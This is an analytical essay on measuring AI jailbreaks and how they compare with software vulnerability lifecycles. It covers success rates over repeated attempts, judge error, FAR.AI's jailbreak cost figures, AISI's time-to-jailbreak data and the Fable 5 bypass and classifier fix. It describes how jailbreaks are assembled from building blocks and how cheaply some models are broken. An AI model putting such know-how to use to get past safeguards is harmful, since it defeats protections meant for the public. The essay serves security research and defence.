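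To check, Biroli made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests. The exponent, measured locally along the curve, rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, and showed no sign of levelling off. Biroli also fitted both models to small numbers of attempts and used them to predict the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 attempts. The trap model was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta model was off by a factor of about 1.7 on one language model and nearly 2 on another.

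Halder and colleagues reported in 2026 that the power law turns exponential after enough attempts. Biroli attributes this to the size of the test set. Any finite list of requests has a hardest one, and once all the others have succeeded, the curve depends only on that request and is exponential. A longer list delays the change. The same explanation may well apply to Llama 3 8B.

Biroli's evidence against a fixed exponent is strong for the models tested, but these were all open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the commercial models whose safeguards matter most. The choice between the Beta and trap models may not matter much for short projections. When fitted to 100 attempts on one of the language models, they were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Longer projections depend on requests whose chances of success are too low for a small test to measure. A request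 with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt and one with a 0.001% chance will both most likely fail all 100 times, so the data look the same for both.

This makes the estimates least reliable where the safeguards are strongest. When Zhang and colleagues repeated one of their Gemma runs on different hardware, the success rate per attempt barely changed, from 0.22% to 0.20%, but the number of requests broken fell from 15 to 8. With only about 20 successes in 10,000 attempts, whether they fell on 8 different requests or 15 was largely luck.

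### At least once, or every time

So far, a jailbreak has counted as successful if it works at least once in *N* attempts. A stricter criterion requires it to work every time, which has probability *p*^*N*. A jailbreak that works on half of all attempts has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but only a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chipmaker Qualcomm, argue that published jailbreak success rates are inflated because they include lucky successes. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if all *k* evaluations gave the verdict "harmful". Raising *k* from one to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge that they tried.

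The decline in the success rate over repeated evaluations came from the judge changing its verdict on borderline answers, not from unreliable jailbreaks. The judges were AI models too, with their own temperature settings, and the decline disappeared completely when Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero. The test set had ten requests, so a single changed verdict moves the rate by ten points, and the exact sizes of the drops deserve little weight. The finding about the judge's temperature is more useful, since few papers report that setting.

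The right rule depends on the attacker. Somebody who wants one document can keep asking until they get a good answer, so "at least once" is right for them, provided they can recognise a good answer. Somebody who packages a jailbreak for unskilled customers, as people did with the scripted exploits that Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh described in 2000, needs it to work nearly every time. "At least once" is the natural rule for estimating how long a model is exposed, with *N* set to the number of attempts an attacker can make before the developer notices.

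### How the judge changes the result

Most researchers use software to judge whether attacks succeed, because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks against three models, with 50 requests each, and scored the results with three judges. The simplest counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third is a language model instructed to check whether the answer is specific and convincing.

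One of the eight attacks scored 96.0% with the first judge, 62.7% with the second and 2.7% with the third. It ranked first among the eight with two judges and last with the other. When the researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the models, they found that 31 merely restated the request, without refusing or helping. The disagreement between judges can't be corrected by treating the third as the strictest, because another attack scored zero with the classifier and 37.3% with the language model.

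Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the damage a judge can do. Let *α* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate that researchers can expect to measure is

*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

In their example, two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. On the first model, it recognises 76% of real successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, it recognises 90% of real successes and counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks considerably less safe only because the judge errs in a different direction. Checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this, so they recommend reporting its errors separately for each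 model and each attack.

Errors of this kind also build up over repeated attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers as harmful. If the errors are independent, the measured success rate with 100 attempts per request will be about 63%. A judge good enough for a single attempt can therefore be useless for measuring ASR@100. Nguyen and colleagues advise validating the whole procedure, including the step that picks the best of many answers.

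Human checks suggest that real judges are much worse than that. On one set of answers, Biroli's main judge flagged 4.4% as harmful and a second judge flagged 0.3%. In a blind audit of 500 answers, people agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. They also found harm in 3% of the answers that both judges had passed. That group held at least 95% of all answers, so the judges probably missed more harmful answers than they caught, though the 3% estimate has an error range of 1% to 9%. The trap model predicted the shape of the curve well with either judge, but Biroli warns that the absolute levels are not rates of human-judged harm.

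Even a perfect judge would need a threshold for how much harm counts as success. Zhang and colleagues graded successful answers on three levels, depending on whether they only alluded to the harmful task, described it in general terms, or gave usable specifics. When all three levels counted as success, the attack worked on 67, 22 and 15 of 100 requests on the three models. When only usable specifics counted, it worked on 24, 8 and 1, a drop of about two thirds on the first two models and over 90% on the third.

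### One test with several thresholds

In June 2026, Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, on 7,826 harmful requests. The requests covered ten categories, from insults and misinformation to cyberattacks and child safety. An open model with its refusals removed ran four families of automated attack. A fast scorer flagged apparent successes during the attacks, and three judge models from different companies then re-examined every flagged answer. Franco counted a jailbreak as confirmed when at least two judges classified the answer as harmful.

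The panel confirmed 1,620 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5. The most successful family of attacks had a success rate of 11.5% against Opus 4.8 and 6.1% against Fable 5. Only five of Fable 5's harmful answers concerned cybersecurity, so a government worried mainly about hacking would have read the results very differently from one worried about misinformation.

The panel was meant to correct for the leniency of a single judge, but it worked less well than it appeared to because one of its three members confirmed 99 to 100% of what it saw. With that vote almost guaranteed, a two-thirds majority needed only one more. In a later revision, Franco replaced the panel with five judges, required four to agree, and added a newer model, Fable 5.1. For the same family of attacks, the rate fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on Opus 4.8 and from 6.1% to 5.0% on Fable 5. The new judges still differ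 widely, with the strictest confirming 20.0% of flagged attempts and the most lenient 66.5%.

Franco kept each judge's votes, so the success rate can be calculated at every threshold. The rates below cover the two attack families tested on all three models.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
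| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate at every threshold in the table, but the order of the other two models depends on the threshold. Opus 4.8 has the highest rate if one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 has the highest if three or more are required. Opus 4.8's rate falls by a factor of more than seven between the first row and the last, while Fable 5.1's falls by a factor of about 2.4, which suggests that more of Opus 4.8's successes were borderline. Franco also used a different attacker model against Fable 5.1, so part of its higher rate may come from a better attacker.

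The models also differ in how often they reply. Opus 4.8 gave some answer to 91.0% of the attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to 56.1%, and an empty reply can't count as harmful. Among attempts that got an answer, the strongest attack on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 succeeded almost equally often, at 10.13% and 9.74%. Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's advantage against that attack came from declining to engage. This matters more for understanding the model's training than for estimating exposure, because an attacker gains nothing from an empty reply.

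All these rates probably omit some successes, because the panel saw only the answers that the fast scorer had flagged. It could throw out false successes but could not add real ones that the scorer had missed.

### Unreliable exploits

Software exploits also fail some of the time. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) had an AI agent write exploits for flaws in Android's core software, then ran each of the 17 working exploits ten times, restarting from a clean virtual machine each time. The median success rate was 90%. Seven exploits worked every time, but one worked only three times out of ten and another only once.

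The failures had ordinary technical causes. Some exploits rely on a race condition, so they must act in the instant between two steps of another process, and background activity on the machine can disrupt the timing. A failed attempt matters less if the exploit can safely try again than if it has crashed the system. The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* also applies to exploits, so chance alone does not distinguish jailbreaks from them. It fits exploits better than it fits many jailbreaks, because a fresh restart makes the attempts close to independent.

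A flaw can be certain even when the exploit for it is unreliable. Shehada and Qian asked the agent to improve its five least reliable exploits. One exploit's success rate rose from 40% to 100% for $7.76 in computing costs, while another's stayed at 30% after $305.43. The Android flaw behind the first exploit was the same before and after, so the 40% reflected the exploit and the conditions it ran in. PHP2Shell also depended on exact timing, but the faulty code was still there after every failed attempt, and a programmer could point to it.

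Partial success is also less of a problem with these exploits. Each one had to take full control of the device and read a secret from a protected file, and a program checked whether it had the secret. Software does have borderline cases, such as a bug that crashes a server but might allow something worse. People argue about how severe those bugs are, but rarely about whether the server crashed.

Nobody can yet point to a faulty line of code that explains a jailbreak's success rate, *p*. The model is a fixed file, so *p* has a definite value for a given prompt and settings, as it does for a race condition. But *p* is hardly ever exactly zero, because a model that picks words at random gives some tiny probability to almost any text, including the harmful answer. A vulnerability therefore cannot be counted as present just because the harmful answer is possible, and someone has to decide how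 high *p* must be for it to count.

The date a jailbreak began to work then depends on that decision. Suppose a new version of a model raises the chance of success on some request from 0.1% to 1% per attempt. A tester who tries once will most likely see a refusal from both versions. One who tries 100 times has a 10% chance of success on the old version and 63% on the new one, and may well record the update as the day the jailbreak appeared. A tester who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of finding it in the old version. To give the event a date that others can check, a developer would have to specify the requests, the number of attempts, the judge and the success rate that counts as "working", and keep them the same across versions.

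## How hard it is to find a new one

A developer with a fixed test for whether a jailbreak works still has to estimate how soon attackers will find another. Lifecycle statistics depend on the assumption that finding a software flaw takes effort that is in short supply. If so, each repair leaves attackers with fewer flaws to find, an effect called depletion. A second party should also rarely find the same flaw independently, which is called rediscovery, so a flaw that one person keeps secret may stay secret.

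Rediscovery can be rare whether a program has few flaws or many. Suppose one program has 20 flaws and outsiders find one a year, at random, while another has 2,000 flaws and outsiders find 100 a year. A secret flaw in either program has the same 5% chance of being found by an outsider within a year. But repairing that flaw removes a twentieth of the flaws in the first program and only a two-thousandth of those in the second, where an attacker can soon find a replacement.

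### Whether repairs use up software flaws

In 2004, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether depletion happens at all. The paper considers a researcher who is the first to find a flaw. Publishing it lets attackers break into machines whose owners are slow to patch, at a total cost *C*<sub>pub</sub>. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless a malicious person finds the same flaw, which has probability *p*. In that case there is a period of secret attacks, costing *C*<sub>priv</sub>, before the flaw becomes public anyway. Publishing therefore reduces the expected damage only if

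*p*(*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>

If the secret attacks cost a quarter as much as the public ones, *p* has to exceed 80%.

To estimate *p*, Rescorla used ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, to count the flaws found in four operating systems as each aged. If repairs were reducing the stock of flaws, discoveries should have become rarer. Regressions showed no significant decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year they first appeared, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for 1999. Pooling all 1,391 flaws produced a downward curve with a half-life of about 2.5 years, but pooling exaggerates depletion because recent programs can't yet have old flaws. Even with that half-life, a flaw would have only a 24% chance of being found within a year.

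The data were also compatible with no depletion at all, which would mean an effectively infinite stock and a *p* close to zero. Ben Laurie, quoted in Bellovin's mailing-list reply *Re: Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), found it hard to believe that any program had infinitely many bugs. In his paper, Rescorla had already suggested a more plausible account, in which some flaws are obvious enough for several people to find, while a large remainder hardly shrinks.

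ICAT often listed only the recent versions of an affected program, which made flaws look younger than they were. *Milk or Wine*, a 2006 study by Ozment and Schechter, avoided this by tracing each flaw through the change history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years, 87 had been there from the start. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Only one of the seven statistical models they tried fitted the data. It put the share of original flaws already found at 67.6%, which leaves roughly 40 still in the code.

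This is good evidence of depletion, though the process was slow. The median original flaw took at least 2.6 years to find, despite the developers' efforts. Ozment and Schechter also had no record of how many people were looking, or how hard, so some of the decline could reflect waning interest. In a longer study, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues examined 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of the browser Firefox and concluded that both became less vulnerable over time.

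### How long a secret flaw stays secret

The best-known figures on rediscovery come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017). This study by RAND, a US research organisation, examined more than 200 exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no public patch. A group of vulnerability researchers had collected the exploits in a private stockpile between 2002 and 2016 and gave RAND rare access to the records.

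The flaws stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after the group found them. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stockpile. That percentage rose sharply with the length of the period measured, from under 1% over 90 days to 40% over the full 14 years. No characteristic of a flaw, such as its type or platform, reliably predicted how long it lasted, although with so few disclosures the study could easily have missed one.

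Ablon and Bogart note that so little overlap could mean either that flaws are so dense that another is usually available, or that they are very hard to find. It could also mean that the group searched differently from the people who publish flaws. Ozment (2005) used other rediscovery data to dispute the idea that flaw hunters are unlikely to find the same flaw, so the low figure may not hold for every kind of hunter. A government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret would want the figure for its own adversaries, which can't be calculated from the RAND data.

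### The price of a jailbreak

One argument against applying any of this to jailbreaks is that they are easy to find and effectively unlimited, so it makes no sense to talk about a shrinking stock. An attacker needs an account and some patience, but no source code. A request can be rephrased in endless ways, so blocking one jailbreak barely sets the attacker back.

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published prices relevant to the first half of this claim. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Some carry the harmful request, and others add a framing, change the form of the text or follow up on the model's answer. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random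 and had one experienced tester put together another 500.

The researchers ran these attacks on models from four companies, using 360 harmful requests split evenly across five domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack first had to work on at least half of a small sample of requests in one domain, then on at least half of a larger sample. The researchers then tried the attacks that passed both tests on all 72 requests in the domain, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least three quarters of them.

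| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

For Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random combinations was a universal jailbreak for at least one domain, as were more than three quarters of the expert's attacks. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an even lower price, $24, for Grok's cyber domain alone. The two figures above $14,000 are statistical lower bounds that depend partly on how many attacks FAR.AI tried, because the actual price can't be determined from a search that finds nothing.

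The criterion was stricter than it looks because an answer counted as harmful only if three AI evaluators agreed. Compared with human labels, together they missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures. If they erred as often on the best attacks as on the labelled sample, a measured success rate of 75% corresponds to a true rate of about 98%, by the formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give for judge errors. Many attacks that really worked on three quarters of the requests would then have failed the criterion, and the prices for Grok and Gemini would be too high.

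In other respects the prices are too low. They cover only what the model providers charge for use, and they apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Timm and colleagues regard them as a measure of relative difficulty for attackers without it. The researchers also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

The most important limit of FAR.AI's test is that it used only fixed attacks, written in advance. It left out methods that repeatedly query a model and adjust the attack based on the response, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Those methods can work especially well against strong safeguards, so the zeros for two models in the table show that they resisted common, ready-made attacks, but don't show that they would resist a determined attacker.

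### How many different jailbreaks there are

The 63 successes against Grok 4.5 are not 63 separate discoveries, because many share building blocks. Timm and colleagues corrected for this in a second cost estimate. For any two attacks, they divided the number of building blocks the two share by the number that appear in either, leaving out blocks common to every attack. Suppose ten equally successful attacks each have an overlap of 0.5 with every other. The correction counts them as

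10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

distinct attacks. With no overlap they would count as ten, and with complete overlap as one.

The second method also assumes an attacker who screens each candidate cheaply and then pays to confirm the promising ones on about 100 requests. Under this method, a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok costs $206, compared with $24 under the first. Cyber goes from the cheapest domain to the most expensive of the four in which Grok failed, though the ranking of the models stays the same. A price of "$24 per jailbreak", like a monthly count, therefore depends on the rule for what counts as a jailbreak.

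The expert's results also suggest fewer underlying weaknesses than the totals imply. The expert's attacks succeeded far more often than the random ones, but mostly in the same places. Across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model, the two sets of success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks more effective against weaknesses that random search had already found.

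If the random sample is representative, several million of the 100 million combinations work on Grok 4.5, so blocking one of them would leave the $58 price unchanged. A classifier that recognised a building block shared by half of the working combinations could roughly double the price. The developer therefore can't deplete the supply of jailbreaks by blocking combinations one by one, but it may be able to do so by targeting the ideas they share.

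### Hours of expert work

Jailbreaks are no longer easy to find for the best-defended models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak, using expert testers who can adapt their attacks as they go. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. AISI had still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

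Xander Davies, who leads the testing team, said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the underlying times were about ten minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second. The ten minutes involved no discovery, because the team used a public attack it already knew. Some of the 40-fold rise therefore came from an old attack no longer working. The seven hours are a better guide to the effort of finding a new attack.

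Times vary widely around the averages. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Across models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the gains in robustness mainly to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Grey Swan AI, more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

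*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026) reports that Davies's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtained hacking advice in about six hours. This is close to the earlier seven hours, but the two figures concern different domains and probably different models, so they don't show that progress has stalled. Davies also says that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders improve, so the time needed could stay the same even if safeguards were getting stronger.

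Six or seven hours is still quick compared with older figures for software. In the RAND data, turning an already discovered flaw into a working exploit took a median of 22 days. That figure counts calendar days, not hours of work, and excludes the search for the flaw. The AISI team has unusual skill and years of practice, so an ordinary attacker might need much longer or never succeed.

Jailbreaks have not obviously run out. AISI reports that joint testing of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. Both companies are among those that have invested most in such safeguards. So far, the evidence that each jailbreak takes more effort to find is stronger than the evidence that fewer remain.

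### Software flaws are becoming cheaper

AI has also changed the comparison by making software flaws much easier to find. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws and write exploits with little human help. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared the vulnerabilities disclosed by 13 of these companies with those disclosed by Chinese and Russian technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude.

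The companies with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others. They also disclosed about 150% more high-impact flaws and took no longer to fix what they found. By June 2026, their monthly total was more than four times its 2025 average. Even a much better tool would have found little if human hunters had already found most of the flaws in this code. The surge suggests that flaws were plentiful and that people found them hard to spot, which were Ablon and Bogart's two explanations.

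Outside researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws, had no access to the model. Those who had previously worked only on the 13 companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code after the launch. They reported about two and a half times as many in other companies' code, and were as likely as before to be active in a given month. They may have run short of flaws that their tools could find in the 13 companies' code. Alternatively, the companies' own teams may have started finding the same flaws first, which would discourage outsiders however many flaws remained.

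Mosk's figures on attacks are weaker evidence of depletion than they appear. The share of the companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a starting level of 1.4%. But when disclosures more than double, that share falls by more than half even if attackers exploit as many flaws as before. In a second comparison, with large companies outside China, the number of exploited flaws did not change. Defenders had found many flaws that attackers weren't using, but there was no visible shortage of flaws for attackers to exploit.

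Mosk's data cover only what companies disclose, not the total stock of vulnerabilities, and Anthropic did not choose the companies at random. The general growth in CVE numbers is even harder to attribute to AI, because it began well before Mythos Preview. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the 2026 total had reached 18,247 by mid-April, up 27.9% on the same period of 2025. Forecasts for the whole year ranged from 50,000 to 70,135, compared with 48,171 in 2025.

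AI may also make rediscovery more common. Rescorla's estimate assumed that hunters find flaws in random order, because different people examine different parts of a program. The paper notes that if everyone found flaws in the same order, any flaw one researcher kept secret would soon be found by someone else. Hunters who give the same code to similar AI models may find flaws in nearly the same order. PHP2Shell may be an example, since Calif and OpenAI reported it on the same day after it had gone unreported for more than a decade. One case is weak evidence, but the 5.7% rediscovery rate from 2002 to 2016 is now a doubtful guide even for software.

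### Depletion and rediscovery at different levels

How hard it is to find a new jailbreak depends on what counts as a new one. If one counts exact prompts, the supply has no limit and Rescorla's extreme case is close to the truth. Two attackers will hardly ever write the same long prompt independently. But a low rediscovery rate for exact prompts is not evidence that keeping a jailbreak secret is safe, because another attacker can use the same idea in different words.

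Jailbreak techniques are more promising. FAR.AI described a large space of attacks using 67 building blocks, most of them public, so many attackers already share them. The two best-defended models resisted every attack FAR.AI built from them, which suggests that developers can defend against known techniques, at least in the domains they care about most. People can still invent new techniques, and nobody knows how many remain to be found.

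A pair of independent teams could estimate that number with a method biologists use to count animals. If one team finds *n*₁ techniques, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* are common to both, the total is roughly

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

If one team finds 20 techniques and another finds 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 30, of which the teams have found 25. If they instead compared 2,000 and 1,500 exact prompts and found no matches, the formula would give no finite estimate. The estimate for techniques would probably be too low, because both teams find the easy ones first and read the same forums, but it would still be more informative than either team's count alone.

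Jailbreaks also don't become scarce gradually, as flaws in OpenBSD did. The expert's attacks included ten universal biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other four domains stayed similar or rose. A new version or a new classifier can eliminate a whole group of jailbreaks at once, and another change might bring some of them back. Ozment and Schechter could follow one set of original flaws for seven and a half years, but Timm and colleagues tested the latest models from four companies at the end of June 2026 and had newer models to test from three of those companies two weeks later.

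A developer can observe depletion more directly by measuring the cost of finding the next jailbreak. It would run a search like FAR.AI's, fix what it found, and then run an equally large search with fresh attacks on the repaired system. If the cost of a universal jailbreak rose from $58 to $60, the fixes would have removed a few examples from a vast supply, but if it rose to $5,000, they would have removed something that many jailbreaks had in common. Ozment and Schechter had to infer depletion from vulnerability reports without knowing how much effort had gone into producing them, whereas a developer attacking its own model can record every attempt and every hour spent.

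## When a jailbreak counts as fixed

A software fix changes a program so that the flawed code path no longer exists. In the web shop whose search box passed text straight to the database, a programmer rewrites the faulty function so that the database never treats a visitor's text as a command. Every string that would have got data out through the flaw now fails, including strings nobody has thought of yet, and anyone who reads the new code can see why. Once a machine runs the repaired version, attackers can't get in through that flaw however often they try. Lifecycle models therefore treat the fix as an end point, and Alexopoulos and colleagues could end each flaw's lifetime on the date of a code change.

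### When software fixes fail

Programmers don't always fix a vulnerability on the first attempt. In *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched 17 bug trackers and vulnerability databases and found 26 Linux kernel fixes that someone had later described as incomplete or incorrect. In 11 cases the first patch repaired only some of the defects, and in the other 15 it repaired them incorrectly or added a new one.

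For most of the 26, the correction came 50 to 200 days after the first patch. A few were corrected the same day, and one took 1,564 days, more than four years. In that case, a programmer meant to clear two neighbouring fields in memory but cleared the first one twice, so the second kept leaking data.

Other programmers understood the flaw but overlooked a copy of it. One patch fixed several of the kernel's file systems but missed another, tmpfs. In 2018, developers reused existing code to support a new family of processors but didn't carry over a security fix from the year before, so the kernel had a flaw on those processors that its developers had already fixed on all the others.

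The 26 cases can't show how common incomplete fixes are, because the search could find only those that someone had noticed and labelled. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study that put the rate at 12% of security fixes. At that rate, if the correction takes about 125 days, the middle of the usual range, incomplete fixes add 15 days to the average flaw's life. That is about 1% of the four-year average, so researchers studying lifetimes can ignore it. The delay matters much more after disclosure, when attackers are reading the patches and owners believe their systems are safe. In a recent example, PHP2Shell needed a second round of patches in November.

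Still, it is clear what counts as a fix even when a software patch is incomplete, because the remaining hole has a location in the code and the second patch has a date. Liu and colleagues searched for such holes automatically. They extracted the pattern of each code change from the patches for 1,615 kernel vulnerabilities, looked for similar components that the patches had missed, and found two more incomplete fixes.

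### What a developer can change

Researchers already doubted whether AI models could be patched in this sense before ChatGPT was released. In July 2022, research centres at Georgetown and Stanford held a workshop on how flaws in AI systems differ from ordinary vulnerabilities. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) reported its conclusions in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*. Patching a model may require expensive retraining or may not be feasible at all, and the retrained model may do worse on ordinary inputs. They expected developers to rely less on remediation, which removes the flaw, and more on mitigation, which only reduces the risk, and to leave more systems online with flaws they knew about.

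Most of the attacks known at the time were laboratory demonstrations, many of them on image and voice recognition, but the prediction about mitigation describes jailbreaks well. The point about expense is less accurate now, because a developer can train a small classifier and put it in front of the model instead of changing the model itself.

A developer can respond to a jailbreak report in several ways. It can give the model more safety training, which may affect how the model behaves on many other requests. It can retrain the classifier on examples of the jailbreak, or lower the score at which the classifier blocks. It can also watch for the jailbreak in its traffic and close the accounts of people who use it, which reduces the number of attempts but doesn't make any single attempt less likely to work.

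An invented example shows why changes to a classifier usually bring more false alarms. Suppose the classifier scores every request. Harmless requests average 0, harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak average 3, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The developer chooses a threshold and blocks every request that scores above it.

| Classifier | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
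|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Threshold at 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Threshold at 2, after retraining raises the harmful average to 4 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Lowering the threshold cuts the misses by a factor of seven and raises the false alarms by the same factor. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the developer blocks about 10,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. Retraining gives a better result because it moves the two groups apart, but it needs examples of the jailbreak and takes longer. The share of misses doesn't reach zero in any row because the curves overlap. There is no flawed code path for the developer to delete, as there was in the web shop.

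Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a real revision of this kind. The company had released Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all questions about biology and passed them to a less capable model. Over several weeks, with advice from outside experts, it rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content. It then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version still generally blocked harmful requests and those with both harmful and legitimate uses. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests sent to the less capable model fell by about 85%.

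Anthropic made that change to help legitimate users, not in response to a jailbreak report, but it shows that a classifier's boundary can move in either direction. Someone who tightens a classifier to stop a jailbreak will hear complaints from people it now blocks by mistake, and will have reason to loosen it later. A programmer who has repaired a search box has no comparable reason to undo the repair.

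### The Fable 5 episode

The best-documented fix of a single jailbreak is the one that ended the export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic released the model on 9 June with what it called its strongest safeguards yet, which outside and internal testers had attacked for thousands of hours in total. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

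The government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June. It barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the same day, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had so far described its evidence only verbally. Anthropic understood the technique to be essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, described the bypass similarly (cited in Willison, 2026). Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models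 over findings this narrow, no company could release a new one.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic went through the report with the government and Amazon, and tested whether other models could do the same things without the jailbreak. Many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested on the exploit (at least eight), even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had only got the model to answer requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless.

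The company trained a new classifier anyway. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards. The Miami Herald reports that CAISI approved the new ones before the controls ended, and quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Users regained access on 1 July. Anthropic and its partners began work on a common severity scale for jailbreaks.

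The new classifier used in the fix flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic promised to reduce these false alarms over time but did not say how many there were, so nobody outside the company can weigh them against the fix's benefit.

The benefit is doubtful in this case. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had reproduced the outputs in Amazon's report, so an attacker could presumably still get them. The fix lowered the jailbreak's success rate on Fable 5, which the government had objected to, but it probably kept very little from anyone. Nearly all the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting the bypass as minor, though CAISI's approval and Moussouris's account both support its version.

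The fix was deployed faster than software fixes usually are, because Fable 5 runs on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control, and users had nothing to install. In the five-date lifecycle, the release of the fix and its arrival on the last machine nearly coincided. With phf, attackers kept exploiting the flaw for months after a correction existed. Developers of open models can't deploy fixes this way, because they can't change the copies that people have already downloaded.

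The date of the fix is clear only if "over 99%" counts as fixed. Anthropic's figure applies to the specific technique in the report. The company did not publish how many trials the figure is based on, which wordings it tried, or how often someone who keeps rephrasing the request succeeds.

### Blocking a whole class from a few examples

A fix that stopped only the reported wording of a jailbreak would be worth little. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) were the first to test whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing one or a few examples. They proposed this as an alternative to building a perfect defence in advance, noting that people had publicly broken even some of the best defences within hours of their release.

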